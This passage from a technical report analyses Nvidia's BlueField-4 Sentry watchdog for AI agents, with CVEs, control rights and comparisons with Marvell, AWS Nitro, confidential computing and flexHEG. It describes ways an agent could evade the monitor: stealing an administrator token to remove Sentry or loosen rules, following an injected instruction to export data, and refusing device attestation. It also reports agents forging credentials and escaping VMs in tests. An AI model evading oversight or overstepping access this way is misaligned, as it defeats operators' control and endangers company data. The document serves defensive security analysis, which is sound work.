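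The BlueField-4 datasheet lists "isolated trust domains" but does not mention these modes, so an operator should confirm which restrictions apply to its cards. In its post on DOCA security, Nvidia claims that attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" the policies a BlueField card enforces. This could be true only if the operator has blocked the host's access to the card's settings.

Because the host has no access to the card, administrators need another way to manage it. BlueField-4 has a built-in management controller, a small separate computer that can monitor and restart the card, and a 1 Gb/s network port reserved for management. An operator can connect this port to a network that the agents' servers cannot reach. The datasheet lists both features, but keeping the management network separate depends on how the operator wires and configures it.

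### What Astra adds

Without Astra, software on the host normally configures the server's ConnectX-9 cards, so an agent with root access might change which machines it can reach through them. With Astra, the operator sends network rules through BlueField's management port, and the ConnectX-9 cards enforce them in hardware. Nvidia claims in its post on Astra that the host can move data through the ConnectX-9 cards but cannot see or change their settings.

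WWT uses the name Astra more broadly, for the whole security domain on BlueField-4 that operates outside the host. Every BlueField-4 has separate cores, but the datasheet limits Astra in the narrower sense to "select" Rubin platforms, so a server with the card may not include it. Nvidia's post describes Astra in the compute trays of the Vera Rubin NVL72, which mainly runs models. Neither document confirms it for the Vera CPU racks where Nvidia expects most agents to run, so an operator that adds other network cards to those racks would need to ask whether Astra is available there.

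### Published flaws in BlueField and DOCA

The card has to accept the host's packets and respond to commands for the network devices it presents. A bug in the code that handles these packets and commands can let an intruder get from the host to the card. Nvidia has disclosed several flaws of this kind.

The table gives each flaw's number in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. Severity scores run from 0 to 10, and a score of 9.0 or higher is critical.

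| Published | Number | Product | Severity | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | CVE-2025-23263 | DOCA-Host | High | Privilege escalation |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-23256 | BlueField | High | Unauthorised changes to data |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-23257 and CVE-2025-23258 | DOCA | High | Privilege escalation |
| October 2025 | CVE-2025-23299 | BlueField and ConnectX | Medium (6.7) | Out-of-bounds write |
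| July 2026 | CVE-2025-23350 and CVE-2025-23351 | BlueField and ConnectX | Critical (9.0) | Out-of-bounds write |
| July 2026 | CVE-2026-65094 | BlueField-3 | Critical (9.0) | Write-what-where |

An out-of-bounds write puts data outside the memory a program has set aside for it. A write-what-where flaw is worse because it lets an attacker choose both the data and the location.

The 2025 flaws are less alarming for Sentry than the 2026 ones. Nvidia's July 2025 bulletin concerns DOCA-Host, which runs on the server rather than the card; Dell's *DSA-2026-108* (2026), an advisory for its own servers, rates the impact as high. Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2025) of 2 September, number 5655, covers BlueField, DOCA and several other networking products. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) warned that these flaws could lead to privilege escalation, data tampering, leaks or loss of service, and heise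 online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* called the BlueField flaw the most dangerous. In its October bulletin, Nvidia announced a fix for a flaw in the management interface. An attacker could exploit that flaw only with high privileges, according to *CVE-2025-23299* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

An attacker needs much less to exploit the critical flaws of July 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) say in the same words that a local user with access to one of the card's virtual devices might be able to run code on the card. CVE-2026-65094 could let a user with few privileges inside a virtual machine do something similar, according to Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks*. An agent confined to a container would not normally have direct access to such a device, but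 an agent that had taken over the host probably would, and Sentry is meant for that situation.

These flaws show that a compromise of the host could sometimes reach the BlueField domain on unpatched cards, contrary to WWT's statement that it "cannot reach" that domain. Secure boot would not have helped, because it checks software before it runs, and flaws like these let an intruder take over approved software that is already running. Attestation could have shown the operator that a card still had a vulnerable version.

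Nvidia found CVE-2026-65094 itself, and Cyber Security News knew of no attacks that used it. Fixes were available on 28 July, according to AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026). None of the bulletins lists BlueField-4, but that is weak evidence that the newer card is safer, because researchers have had less time to examine it. Operators have to patch the watchdog as promptly as they patch the host.

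### Who can change what Sentry does

Three parties can normally change how a BlueField card behaves, though their exact rights over Sentry may differ from the usual arrangement described here.

| Party | What it can change | Credentials it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Firmware, DOCA and Sentry's own code | Private keys for signing software |
| Data centre operator | The card's mode, the software on it and Sentry's rules | Administrator accounts on the card, its management controller and the software that manages all the cards |
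| Customer's administrators | The host, OpenShell's policies and any Sentry rules the operator lets them set | Administrator accounts on the host and in OpenShell |

Nvidia writes the software, but the operator normally has to install each update. Someone who stole Nvidia's signing keys could produce a fake version of Sentry that passed the startup checks, but would still need a way to get it onto the cards.

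A company that runs its own data centre fills both of the other roles. In a rented data centre, the cloud provider controls the card and the customer has no access to its management functions. Nvidia designed Astra for this arrangement. The provider then runs the watchdog that monitors the customer's agents, and its administrators could read any traffic that Tower decrypts. The customer's contract should specify who may change the rules and who may see the records.

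### An agent with an administrator's credentials

Using the operator's credentials is probably the easiest way to defeat Sentry. A large site would configure its cards centrally, and Nvidia offers the DOCA Platform Framework for this. It installs firmware and services on thousands of cards through Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. Nvidia advertises that staff can use "the same tooling" for the cards as for the rest of their infrastructure, so the same accounts may control both.

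Suppose the sales agent finds an access token for that framework in a configuration file and can reach the framework over the network. It could then use the token to make the framework remove Sentry from the agent's own card, or load more permissive rules on every card in the building. The cards would accept either change because it came from an authorised account through the proper channel. Their memory would still be separate from the host's, and all their software would still carry valid signatures. Attestation would reveal that Sentry was missing, but it would reveal a change to the rules only if the card also reported a fingerprint of them.

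OpenAI's agents did something close to this with forged credentials on 19 July. Badly stored credentials are also common. Nvidia's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's security testers examined AI agents over six months and repeatedly found passwords and keys in plain text, weak access control and no limits on outbound connections.

Management software can also have flaws. On 22 September 2026 Nvidia published bulletin 5879 on its Infrastructure Controller, which automates the management of physical servers. The bulletin covers 14 flaws, according to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026). The worst, CVE-2026-65113, had a severity score of 9.8 because the software contained hard-coded login details. Version 2.0 fixes all 14. Security NEXT does not mention BlueField, so the flaw may not have exposed any cards, but a similar flaw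 in a tool that manages them could let an attacker bypass the other safeguards.

An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the cards' management system on a separate network with its own accounts, though this loses some of the convenience that Nvidia advertises. The operator could also require two people to approve any change that weakens Sentry, and have a system outside the data centre raise an alarm when a card stops reporting. Companies increasingly give agents administrator credentials to run their infrastructure, but an agent should never manage the card that monitors it.

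### "Nvidia monitors Nvidia"

Nvidia makes the processors that run the agents, the OpenShell runtime that confines them, and Sentry, which checks on both. The German technology site Hardwareluxx raised this objection in its headline, *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("Nvidia monitors Nvidia") (Schilling, 2026). The headline accurately describes Sentry's checks on OpenShell, but it is slightly unfair when applied to the agents, which will often use models from Anthropic, OpenAI or another company.

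Part of the objection is technical, because products from one company may fail together. CVE-2025-23350 affects both BlueField and ConnectX, so a single flaw could expose both the card that sets Astra's network rules and the cards that enforce them. The processors have less in common. Vera uses Nvidia's own Olympus cores, while BlueField-4 uses Arm's Neoverse V2 cores, so an error in one design would not automatically appear in the other.

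The other part is commercial. *Nvidia's scale-in play* (Vellante, 2026), an analysis based on an interview with Nvidia's head of networking, predicts that BlueField's new role will increase trust in agents and deepen Nvidia's "foothold on the ecosystem". A company that writes its safety rules for Sentry would find it harder to switch to another maker's hardware. If OpenShell failed, Nvidia would also have an interest in how Sentry's findings were presented, although the records belong to the operator and can go straight to another company's security tools.

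Nvidia's best answer may be that other companies' security software can run on the same card. VentureBeat reports that Cisco has extended its firewall to BlueField, and that a company can use Cisco's checks at the edge of the network alongside CrowdStrike's inside the OpenShell sandbox. If Nvidia's rules missed an attack, Cisco's might catch it. But any program on the card depends on Nvidia's hardware and firmware, so an intruder who took over the card could disable Cisco's firewall along with Sentry.

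Attestation is of limited help with this objection. It can assure a customer that a card is running the software Nvidia released, which is useful against intruders. But it doesn't show whether that software is trustworthy, and the chain of trust behind the card's signature normally leads back to Nvidia. WWT recommends that companies plan to link attestation to their identity systems. A database could then refuse any server whose card had failed its check, but the check would still rely on Nvidia's definition of a good card.

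### Which code outsiders can inspect

OpenShell's code is public, so outsiders can look for flaws in the sandbox, the supervisor and the policy prover. Public code can still be flawed, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) warned in August of vulnerabilities in multiple versions of OpenShell. OpenShell runs on the host, so its public code does little to resolve doubts about the watchdog on the card.

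Sentry is harder to inspect than Tower. Two of Tower's main parts, Envoy and Open Policy Agent, are open source, so anyone can read the standard versions, though their licences let Nvidia modify them without publishing the changes. Nvidia offers libraries, programming interfaces and sample applications for DOCA, but its DOCA page does not offer source code for Sentry or Argus.

A customer can still unpack Nvidia's prebuilt containers, scan them for components with known flaws and test how they respond to attacks. But it apparently cannot read the code that matches Argus's findings to Tower's traffic, or the firmware underneath. Nvidia could address much of the "Nvidia monitors Nvidia" objection by publishing that code or letting an independent laboratory review it.

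### Required hardware and the agents left out

Sentry needs a BlueField-4 card in each server that runs agents. Nvidia sells the card in a standard plug-in format as well as in custom formats for its own systems, and Argus can read the memory of both x86 and Arm servers. So a company could in principle add Sentry to a server without a Vera processor, though Nvidia's published complete design uses Vera. Servers with BlueField-3 can run Argus but do not meet the stated requirement for Sentry.

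Besides the card, the operator has to pay for the management network, maintenance of another operating system in every server, and staff who can write and update the rules. Nvidia supports DOCA in production through AI Enterprise, its commercial software subscription. Sentry has no public price, so outsiders can't calculate the cost per agent.

Many agents will run on machines without a BlueField card. According to Gibson, the reference architecture extends to Nvidia's personal and desktop computers (RTX Spark, DGX Spark and DGX Station). Nvidia places BlueField-4 in its rack systems, so agents on these smaller machines, like those on ordinary laptops, would presumably have OpenShell's protection but not Sentry's. In a public cloud, a customer could use Sentry only if the provider had installed the cards and offered it as a service. Windows hosts would lack Argus, which supports only Linux.

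These gaps can also weaken supervision of the agents that have a card. Nvidia notes in its October post that agents may start other agents to work with them. If the sales agent can send tasks to an agent on an employee's laptop, the second agent could do something that Sentry would have blocked. Tower would see the message assigning the task, but not the resulting work.

### The claim of 20% more agents

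Nvidia's October announcement, as Gibson reproduces it, says that Sentry "boosts agent capacity by up to 20%". It gives no test, workload or baseline.

The gain would have to come from the processor time that the card frees on the host. If processor time is what limits the number of agents, the gain is easy to calculate:

*gain in capacity = share of processor time freed ÷ (1 − share freed)*

A 20% gain requires the card to free one sixth of the host's processor time, or about 15 of the 88 cores in a Vera CPU. If security work took up 5% of the host's time, the gain would be only 5.3%. One sixth is high for monitoring alone, but it may be realistic for a server that also decrypts traffic, inspects every message and runs a software firewall.

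The baseline matters even more than the percentage, because the calculation assumes that the company would otherwise run equivalent checks on the host. A company without such checks would free no processor time by adding Sentry, and OpenShell still uses the host's processor either way. The gain would also shrink if the server ran out of memory before processor time. The buyer also pays for the card, which has 64 cores of its own.

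A fair test would run the same agents under the same rules, with the checks first on the host and then on the card, and compare how many agents each setup could support at the same speed. Until Nvidia or a customer publishes such a test, the 20% figure is best read as a plausible upper limit for servers with heavy security work.

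## Comparison with Marvell agent gateways and AWS Nitro

Other companies also run security functions on separate cards. The US chip company Marvell has published a design that puts a gateway for agents' tool requests on its own DPU. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has built its cloud servers around such cards since 2017. Both companies move controls off the host, as Nvidia does with Sentry, but neither set out to detect a misbehaving agent.

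### Marvell's gateway in front of the tools

Marvell's *Agentic AI at Scale*, a white paper produced with Red Hat and F5, is mainly about cost. Programs that offer tools through MCP, known as MCP servers, have to decrypt each connection and check who is calling before they do any useful work. Marvell calls this overhead an "infra-tax" and moves it to an OCTEON card, its DPU. The card runs NGINX Plus, a commercial proxy from F5, which handles a request in these steps:

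1. The agent's program obtains an access token from an identity provider, in this case the open-source Keycloak. The token is a signed statement of who the caller is.
2. The program opens an encrypted connection and sends the token with its request. NGINX Plus ends the connection on the card and decrypts the request.
3. NGINX Plus checks the token's signature, expiry time, issuer and intended recipient. It stores the issuer's public keys, so it does not have to contact Keycloak each time.
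4. If the token fails, NGINX Plus returns an error. Otherwise it reads the session identifier and forwards the request to the MCP server that handled the earlier requests in that session.

The last step is necessary because an MCP server keeps a record of each session, and a different server would not have that record.

Marvell says the design provides encryption at line rate, more predictable response times and room for more MCP servers on each machine. The white paper contains no measurements to support these claims.

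### The Netdev design and its results

Some measurements come from a related design in *DPU-Offloaded TLS Termination and Session Routing for Stateful MCP Traffic* (Bhamidipati and Inavolu, 2026), which two Marvell engineers presented in July 2026 at NetDevConf, a Linux networking conference. The design replaces NGINX Plus with a program called ktls-proxy. It uses the OpenSSL library to set up each encrypted connection, then gives the keys to the card's own kernel, which encrypts and decrypts the data.

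The proxy checks tokens much as NGINX Plus does, and a request with a bad token never reaches an MCP server. When an agent starts a session, the proxy picks a server in rotation, reads the session identifier from the server's reply and records which server issued it. Later requests with that identifier go to the same server. The identifier is visible only after decryption, as Bhamidipati and Inavolu note in their abstract, so a card that could not decrypt the traffic could not route it correctly. The proxy forwards requests to the servers as unencrypted HTTP over an isolated network.

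The engineers measured how many new encrypted connections per second the card could accept, with and without its dedicated encryption circuits:

| Processor cores | Without the circuits | With the circuits | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 3,998 | 5.3 times |
| 2 | 1,266 | 7,620 | 6.0 times |
| 8 | 4,953 | 19,512 | 3.9 times |
| 12 | 7,225 | 20,426 | 2.8 times |
| 22 | 14,100 | 20,426 | 1.4 times |

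With the circuits, the rate was the same on 12 cores as on 22, so something other than the cores was probably limiting it.

The test used NGINX, not ktls-proxy, which still encrypts data in software. It also measured only connection setup. The slides give no figures for checking tokens, routing sessions or carrying large messages, so the results cannot be compared with Tetrate's throughput tests on BlueField-3.

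The circuits matter most when many separate devices connect. If the 11,000 agents that Nvidia says fit in one rack each opened a new connection every ten seconds, they would need 1,100 connections per second, which two cores handled without the circuits. A million laptops and phones that each connected once a minute would need almost 17,000 per second. Eight cores with the circuits handled more than that, but 22 cores without them did not. Bhamidipati and Inavolu have the second situation in mind, since their slides describe AI applications on millions of mobile devices and laptops.

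### Marvell's card and Sentry

Once Marvell's card has decrypted a request, it can read the same contents DOCA Tower would, including the tool's name and the values the agent supplied. Both Marvell designs use this access only to check identity and route sessions. Neither monitors an agent's behavior over time or reads the host's memory. Reading that memory would reveal little about the agent, because the host runs the tools. The agent's prompts and the model's replies don't pass through this gateway.

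The gateway therefore blocks callers without a valid token but lets through harmful requests from callers that have one. If the sales agent called *export_customers* with a genuine token, the card would forward the request, and only the MCP server could refuse it. An operator could probably add a rule about tool names to the proxy, because the names are already available there. The slides also list running an Envoy-based gateway for AI models among the jobs a DPU can do. Much of the difference from Tower is thus in the software and its rules. According to NetDevConf's summary of the talk, the MCP design works on commodity DPUs without kernel changes.

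The card checks tokens against stored keys without contacting the issuer, so a cancelled token may keep working until it expires. To stop an agent immediately, the operator would have to block it on the card. The proxy also passes each valid token to the MCP server unchanged, so a compromised server could copy it and try it elsewhere. Checking each token's intended recipient limits this risk, as long as each tool requires its own tokens.

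Marvell's gateway protects tools, and the data behind them, from unauthorised callers. Sentry is on the agent's side of the connection, where it can restrict requests to any destination, but only for agents on servers with a BlueField-4. The gateway covers every agent that calls the tools behind it, including agents on employees' laptops, which Sentry can't monitor. The gateway doesn't protect a tool on another company's servers, or one that the company's own scheduling software has placed on a machine without a DPU. A company could reasonably use both products to limit what its agents send and what its tools accept.

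### How Nitro divides a server

AWS rents out virtual machines, which it calls instances, and several customers may share one physical server. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, part of the company's security design paper, describes each server as two domains. The main board has the processors and memory that run customers' programs. The Nitro Cards, which AWS designs itself, handle networking, storage and management, and all communication between the server and the outside passes through them. The cards also encrypt stored data and traffic between instances on compatible servers. Unencrypted copies of the encryption keys exist only in the cards' memory, which neither customers' programs nor AWS staff can read.

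The main card, called the Nitro Controller, is the only route by which AWS's management systems can send commands to the server. It also controls how the server starts, with the help of a security chip on the main board:

1. The security chip holds the main processors in reset, so they can't run anything.
2. The Nitro Controller checks its own software. If anything has changed, the keys needed to continue stay locked and AWS takes the server out of service.
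3. The Controller checks the main board's firmware.
4. The security chip releases the processors, which start from the firmware that the Controller has just checked.
5. If the server will run virtual machines, the Controller loads a known-good copy of the hypervisor, the software that keeps them apart.

After startup, the security chip still intercepts attempts to change the firmware. This especially matters for "bare metal" instances, where a customer rents the whole server without a hypervisor and controls all its main processors. Nitro then has to work with an untrusted host, as Sentry does after an agent has taken it over. The customer can run any software on the main board but can't rewrite the firmware or take over the cards.

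AWS applies similar restrictions to its own staff. Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that nobody at AWS can log in to Nitro servers or read an instance's memory. Administrators can only send a limited set of commands, none of which can access customers' data, and Nitro checks and logs each one.

Nitro includes one form of behaviour monitoring, which covers only its own components. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the hypervisor and the Nitro Controller never initiate communication with another system and only respond to commands. Even logs stay on the Controller until AWS's management system collects them. An attempt by either component to start a connection would indicate a bug or an intruder, so AWS designed the system to block the attempt and raise an alarm. This rule should produce very few false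 alarms because normal behaviour is so narrow, but no equally simple rule exists for an agent whose job is to contact databases, websites and other agents.

### The 2023 review and the 2026 proof

AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review seven of its claims about Nitro. Three of these are that AWS staff cannot log in to the servers, that management commands cannot reach customers' content and that the servers run only tested, signed software. The German version of the review, *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), concludes that the design fully supports all seven claims.

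They based that conclusion on AWS's documents and interviews with Nitro's engineers. They did no practical testing, and they did not assess the Nitro Cards, the cards' firmware, the hypervisor or physical security. They also warn that they cannot guarantee AWS built the system as designed. The review is good evidence that the design has no planned back door for staff, but it provides little evidence about whether an intruder could exploit a bug in a card.

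According to the review, an administrator's token for Nitro covers only particular servers and soon expires. Quotas limit how many systems someone could affect by misusing authorised access, and there is no emergency procedure for bypassing the controls. AWS also monitors administrators' commands for suspicious patterns. Similar limits on the software that manages BlueField cards would make it much harder for an agent with one stolen token to remove Sentry from a whole data centre.

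AWS has since strengthened part of what the review left out. In June 2026 it released the Nitro Isolation Engine on servers with its Graviton5 processor. InfoQ (2026) reports that instances on these servers were the first in a major public cloud with formally verified isolation between virtual machines. The engine, a small part of the hypervisor, controls all access to virtual machines' memory, processor state and devices. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through it, so a bug there should not expose a customer's data.

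AWS engineers wrote a mathematical proof that one virtual machine cannot read or change another's private data. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) puts the proof at 330,000 lines, all checked by computer. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the hardware and the Rust compiler work correctly. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs. It has extended the Nitro Isolation Engine to more Graviton5 instances, according to its announcement of the R9g series.

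This work is relevant to agents because OpenAI's strongest models escaped hardened virtual machines in the company's own tests. A proven hypervisor is meant to prevent such an escape, whereas Sentry is meant to detect and contain an agent that has already escaped. The proof would not help against an agent that stayed inside its virtual machine and misused its network access.

### Nitro and Sentry

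Suppose the company runs its sales agent on an AWS instance, and the agent follows a hidden instruction to export the customer list. The Nitro Cards handle the agent's packets, but if the agent uses TLS, as it normally would, they cannot decrypt the request and would carry the export like any other traffic. Nitro isolates customers from one another and from AWS's controls, but it does not evaluate the purpose of a customer program's actions.

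Nitro's restrictions also rule out a tool like DOCA Argus, because a provider that scanned customers' memory for suspicious programs would need access that AWS says nobody has. Argus may read only the kernel's records, but customers would have to trust the provider not to read more. A company that runs Sentry in its own data centre avoids this conflict because it controls both the card and the host. Customers who rent their servers have to choose between a provider that can inspect their agents and one that cannot read their memory.

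Nitro can stop an agent more completely than Sentry apparently can. The Nitro Controller can order the hypervisor to shut down a virtual machine, and it can stop or reset a bare-metal server through the main board. Either would end the agent's program, whereas a Sentry quarantine probably leaves it running without network access. But the Controller acts on commands from AWS's management systems, which customers use to stop their own instances, so a person or other software has to detect the problem first.

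A customer could build part of Sentry on top of Nitro by running the agent in one instance and a gateway like Tower in another, then setting network rules that let the agent reach only the gateway. AWS enforces those rules outside the agent's virtual machine, so an agent with root access there could not remove them. This would control traffic out of band without a BlueField card, but it would have no equivalent of Argus. The traffic control would fail if the agent obtained cloud credentials that let it change the rules.

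Sentry and Nitro protect different parties. Nvidia's launch post compares its platform to a web browser, which isolates each page so that a rogue one cannot infect the rest of the computer. In that comparison, the agent is the rogue page, and Sentry protects the company and any outside systems the agent might attack. Nitro protects a customer's programs and data from other customers and AWS staff, and AWS's own systems from customers. If a customer runs a harmful agent, Nitro shields the agent's memory from AWS staff as it would any other program's.

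## Comparison with confidential computing and hardware for outside verifiers

AWS says its staff cannot read customers' memory, and customers largely have to trust AWS's design to ensure this. Confidential computing removes some of the need for trust by having the processor encrypt a customer's memory while the program runs, so an operator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Attestation lets the customer check what is running before sending any secrets. Researchers have proposed related hardware that would let a regulator or a foreign government check how a company uses AI chips. Both kinds of hardware guard against an operator who may cheat, whereas Sentry helps the operator control a misbehaving agent.

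### Encrypted memory on CPUs and GPUs

Confidential computing usually protects a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. The hypervisor can still start and stop the machine and decide how much memory it gets, but it cannot read the memory's contents. The design treats the hypervisor, the system administrators and the computer's input and output devices as untrusted, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). Those devices include network cards such as BlueField.

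Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, which Intel provides through TDX and AMD through SEV. In May 2026 the software company Red Hat (2026) listed support for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, with Rubin to follow. Before the operating system can use one of these GPUs, a circuit on the chip checks that the GPU's owner has not tampered with its firmware.

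Nvidia claims that confidential computing on the Vera Rubin NVL72 covers the full rack. The Vera CPU supports it too, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. Nvidia recommends that CPU for running agents under Sentry, so some customers may want both protections on one machine.

Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes three parties that have reasons to distrust one another. A model's developer fears that the data centre's operator will steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Customers fear that the operator or the developer will read their data. The operator fears that other people's software will attack its servers. Encrypted memory mainly addresses the first two fears, while Sentry comes closer to addressing the third.

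Encryption does little to control an agent's behaviour. If the sales agent finds an attacker's instruction in a spreadsheet, it may follow that instruction just as readily inside encrypted memory, because the customer approved every program there. Nvidia also lists flaws in applications, deliberate shutdowns by the operator and the security of network connections as problems that its design leaves to others.

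### One attestation exchange

Suppose a developer lets the company run its model in a rented data centre, but delivers the weights in encrypted form. The confidential virtual machine starts without the key and has to earn it. The steps below follow Nvidia's description, except for the random number, which is standard in protocols of this type:

1. A small helper program inside the virtual machine contacts the developer's key service, which runs somewhere the data centre does not control.
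2. The key service replies with a challenge, normally a new random number.
3. The helper asks the CPU and the GPU for signed reports on the firmware and software they have loaded. The reports include the random number, so the operator cannot reuse a report from an earlier, honest start.
4. The key service forwards the reports to a verification service. This checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints in the reports with a list of known-good values. For the GPU, it can pass the check on to Nvidia's own attestation service.
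5. If everything matches, the key service returns a token, which the helper exchanges for the key.
6. The key arrives in the encrypted memory, and the virtual machine decrypts the weights there.

If the operator had altered the virtual machine's kernel to copy every prompt, the kernel's fingerprint would not match and the key would never arrive. The operator could still switch the machine off, but would learn nothing from doing so.

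The developer now has to trust the companies that made the chips. The security company CENSUS evaluated confidential GPUs in cloud systems and found that the core attestation steps worked as expected, but relied on firmware that outsiders cannot verify. It also found that the way the chips sign their reports concentrates trust in the vendors. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Customers of confidential computing therefore face much the same problem as Sentry's customers, who cannot read the code on the card.

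### Why Argus cannot see inside

Nvidia says that its confidential containers stop privileged users of the host from exposing a program's contents through memory inspection. DOCA Argus works by inspecting memory, and there is no reason for the processor to exempt it, since a BlueField card normally belongs to the operator. If Argus tried to read a confidential virtual machine's memory by DMA, it would get scrambled data or an error, depending on the processor. That memory includes the kernel records Argus needs.

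Argus could still read the host's kernel, where a virtual machine typically appears as a single process. It could confirm that the sales agent's virtual machine was running, but not that the approved harness was running inside it. If an intruder started *report-sync* there, Argus would not detect it. A rule that requires every request to come from an approved program would either block all the agent's requests or have to be removed.

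DOCA Tower has a milder version of the problem. A confidential virtual machine's packets still reach the network card, because the machine normally exchanges data with the card through a small area of memory that it leaves unencrypted. But Nvidia tells customers to set up their own secure channels for that traffic, so Tower could read the requests only if the customer's virtual machine accepted the operator's certificate. That would give the operator the prompts and records that the customer had encrypted the memory to hide. Without the certificate, Tower could filter connections only by address.

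Nvidia does not appear to have published a way to combine Sentry with Confidential Computing. Its cybersecurity page lists the two products separately and describes no link between them. Nvidia's deployment guide, *DOCA Argus Service*, gives IOMMU settings for ordinary virtual machines and for servers without virtual machines, but no instructions for encrypted memory.

Nvidia's *DOCA Documentation v3.2.0* announced that Argus supports Kata Containers and two more hypervisors, Hyper-V and VMware ESXi. Support for Kata does not necessarily extend to Nvidia's confidential containers, though a buyer could easily assume it does because they also use Kata. Kata can create both ordinary and encrypted virtual machines, and Argus may support only the ordinary ones.

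A company could avoid much of the conflict by protecting the model and the agent differently. It could run the model on a Vera Rubin system in confidential memory, which hides the weights, and the agent on a Vera CPU in ordinary memory, which Argus can read. This fits Nvidia's division of work between the two machines. It would suit a company that runs an outside developer's model in its own data centre, but not one that rents servers and wants to hide its agent's data from the provider.

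### What a standard for trusted devices would allow

TDISP, a newer standard in the PCIe specification, could let a confidential virtual machine choose to admit a card. Williams (2025), in *PCI/TSM*, a set of proposed changes to Linux, describes TDISP as a way to extend the machine's trust boundary to a device, which can then read and write the machine's private memory by DMA.

In outline, the computer and the card first prove their identities and encrypt the link between them. The card then locks its settings so that the operator cannot change them unnoticed. The processor opens the private memory to the card only after the virtual machine has checked a report on the card and accepted it.

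Linux developers are adding these functions in stages. Williams's changes of October 2025 covered the encrypted link. In February, *PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026) proposed adding the steps for locking and accepting a device on AMD processors. The two remaining stages were direct access to private memory and attestation of the device. Argus would need direct access to read anything, and a cautious customer would also want attestation.

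Argus might adapt to TDISP fairly easily in one respect, because it already identifies each virtual machine by the virtual network device attached to it, and TDISP also admits devices one interface at a time. But according to Nvidia's service guide, Argus currently runs with privileges that let it read the whole system's memory, and it could not rely on that access for encrypted virtual machines. The card would also have to support TDISP. BlueField-4 supports SPDM, one of the protocols TDISP uses, but the standard requires more than that.

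The bigger difficulty is that TDISP lets the virtual machine decide whether to accept the card. This makes sense when the operator is the suspect, but in Sentry's case the suspect is the agent inside the virtual machine, which could refuse the card if it had taken over the kernel. Sentry would have to treat a refusal as a violation and cut the network connection. That should work reasonably well, since a well-behaved agent has no need to refuse the card.

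If the operator's card can read a customer's private memory, it could also copy that memory to the operator. Before letting the card read its memory, the customer's virtual machine should therefore check that the card is running an approved version of Argus that reports only what the customer has agreed to.

### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

Confidential computing protects a customer who chooses to use it. A regulator or treaty partner has a harder task, because the chips' owner may not want anyone to know how it uses them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for this case, called flexHEG. It is intended for states that might agree to limit dangerous AI development if each could check on the others without exposing its own secrets.

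The design puts each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions that enter or leave the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt them, record them and sign statements about them. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate tamper sensor triggers a circuit that wipes the secret keys, including the one used to sign the statements. The owner or a treaty could also require the circuit to destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

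The guarantee processor could only report, or it could also enforce rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest rules such as these:

- The chip works only if it can show that it is close to a trusted landmark.
- Computations above a certain size need a licence that has not expired.
- A model trained on these chips can run only on other approved chips, with its safeguards in place.
- Training stops if the model scores above a limit on a test of dangerous abilities.

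Suppose a treaty requires a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a company trains one on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. The company would reach the limit after about 116 days. Until then, the guarantee processors could add up their counts and sign a statement that the total was below 10²⁶. The treaty partners would see that statement but not the exact total, the data or the model. At the limit, the processors could stop the chips unless the company had a licence.

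The owner of the chips could set the rules alone, or several states might have to approve every change. A guarantee processor could also block its chip if the owner had not installed the latest firmware within a set period, such as three months. Sentry's operator has much more freedom, and can normally loosen the rules, skip an update or remove the software.

Because rival states would have to trust the guarantee processor, Petrie and colleagues want its design to be fully open source. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest that inspectors could scan randomly chosen chips and compare them with the published design. Alternatively, each enclosure could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, acting by majority vote. These measures would partly answer the objection that "Nvidia monitors Nvidia", and a buyer could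 reasonably ask for something similar on BlueField.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee processor cannot detect what people do with a result. If a chip searches a program for security flaws, the computation looks the same whether the owner plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. Sentry has the same limitation with harmful requests that its rules permit. The guarantee processor scheme would also not cover chips without an enclosure, so Petrie and colleagues expect it to govern only the largest AI projects. A state that makes its own chips could leave an agreement gradually by producing ordinary ones.

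A worldwide system that can switch off AI chips could also be abused for political ends, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge. They would reduce this risk by requiring several major states to approve each rule, or by using the hardware only for verification, not enforcement.

### Network cards as verifiers

Petrie and Aarne also describe a network-monitoring version that is closer to Sentry. A card that works as the guarantee processor replaces the network card connecting a server's AI chips to other servers. Such cards are already programmable, and they can encrypt traffic at high speed and read a GPU's memory by DMA. An operator can swap one maker's card for another's, so other companies could build this version with less help from Nvidia. Petrie and Aarne cite Amazon's Nitro as a precedent for using the card as a security boundary.

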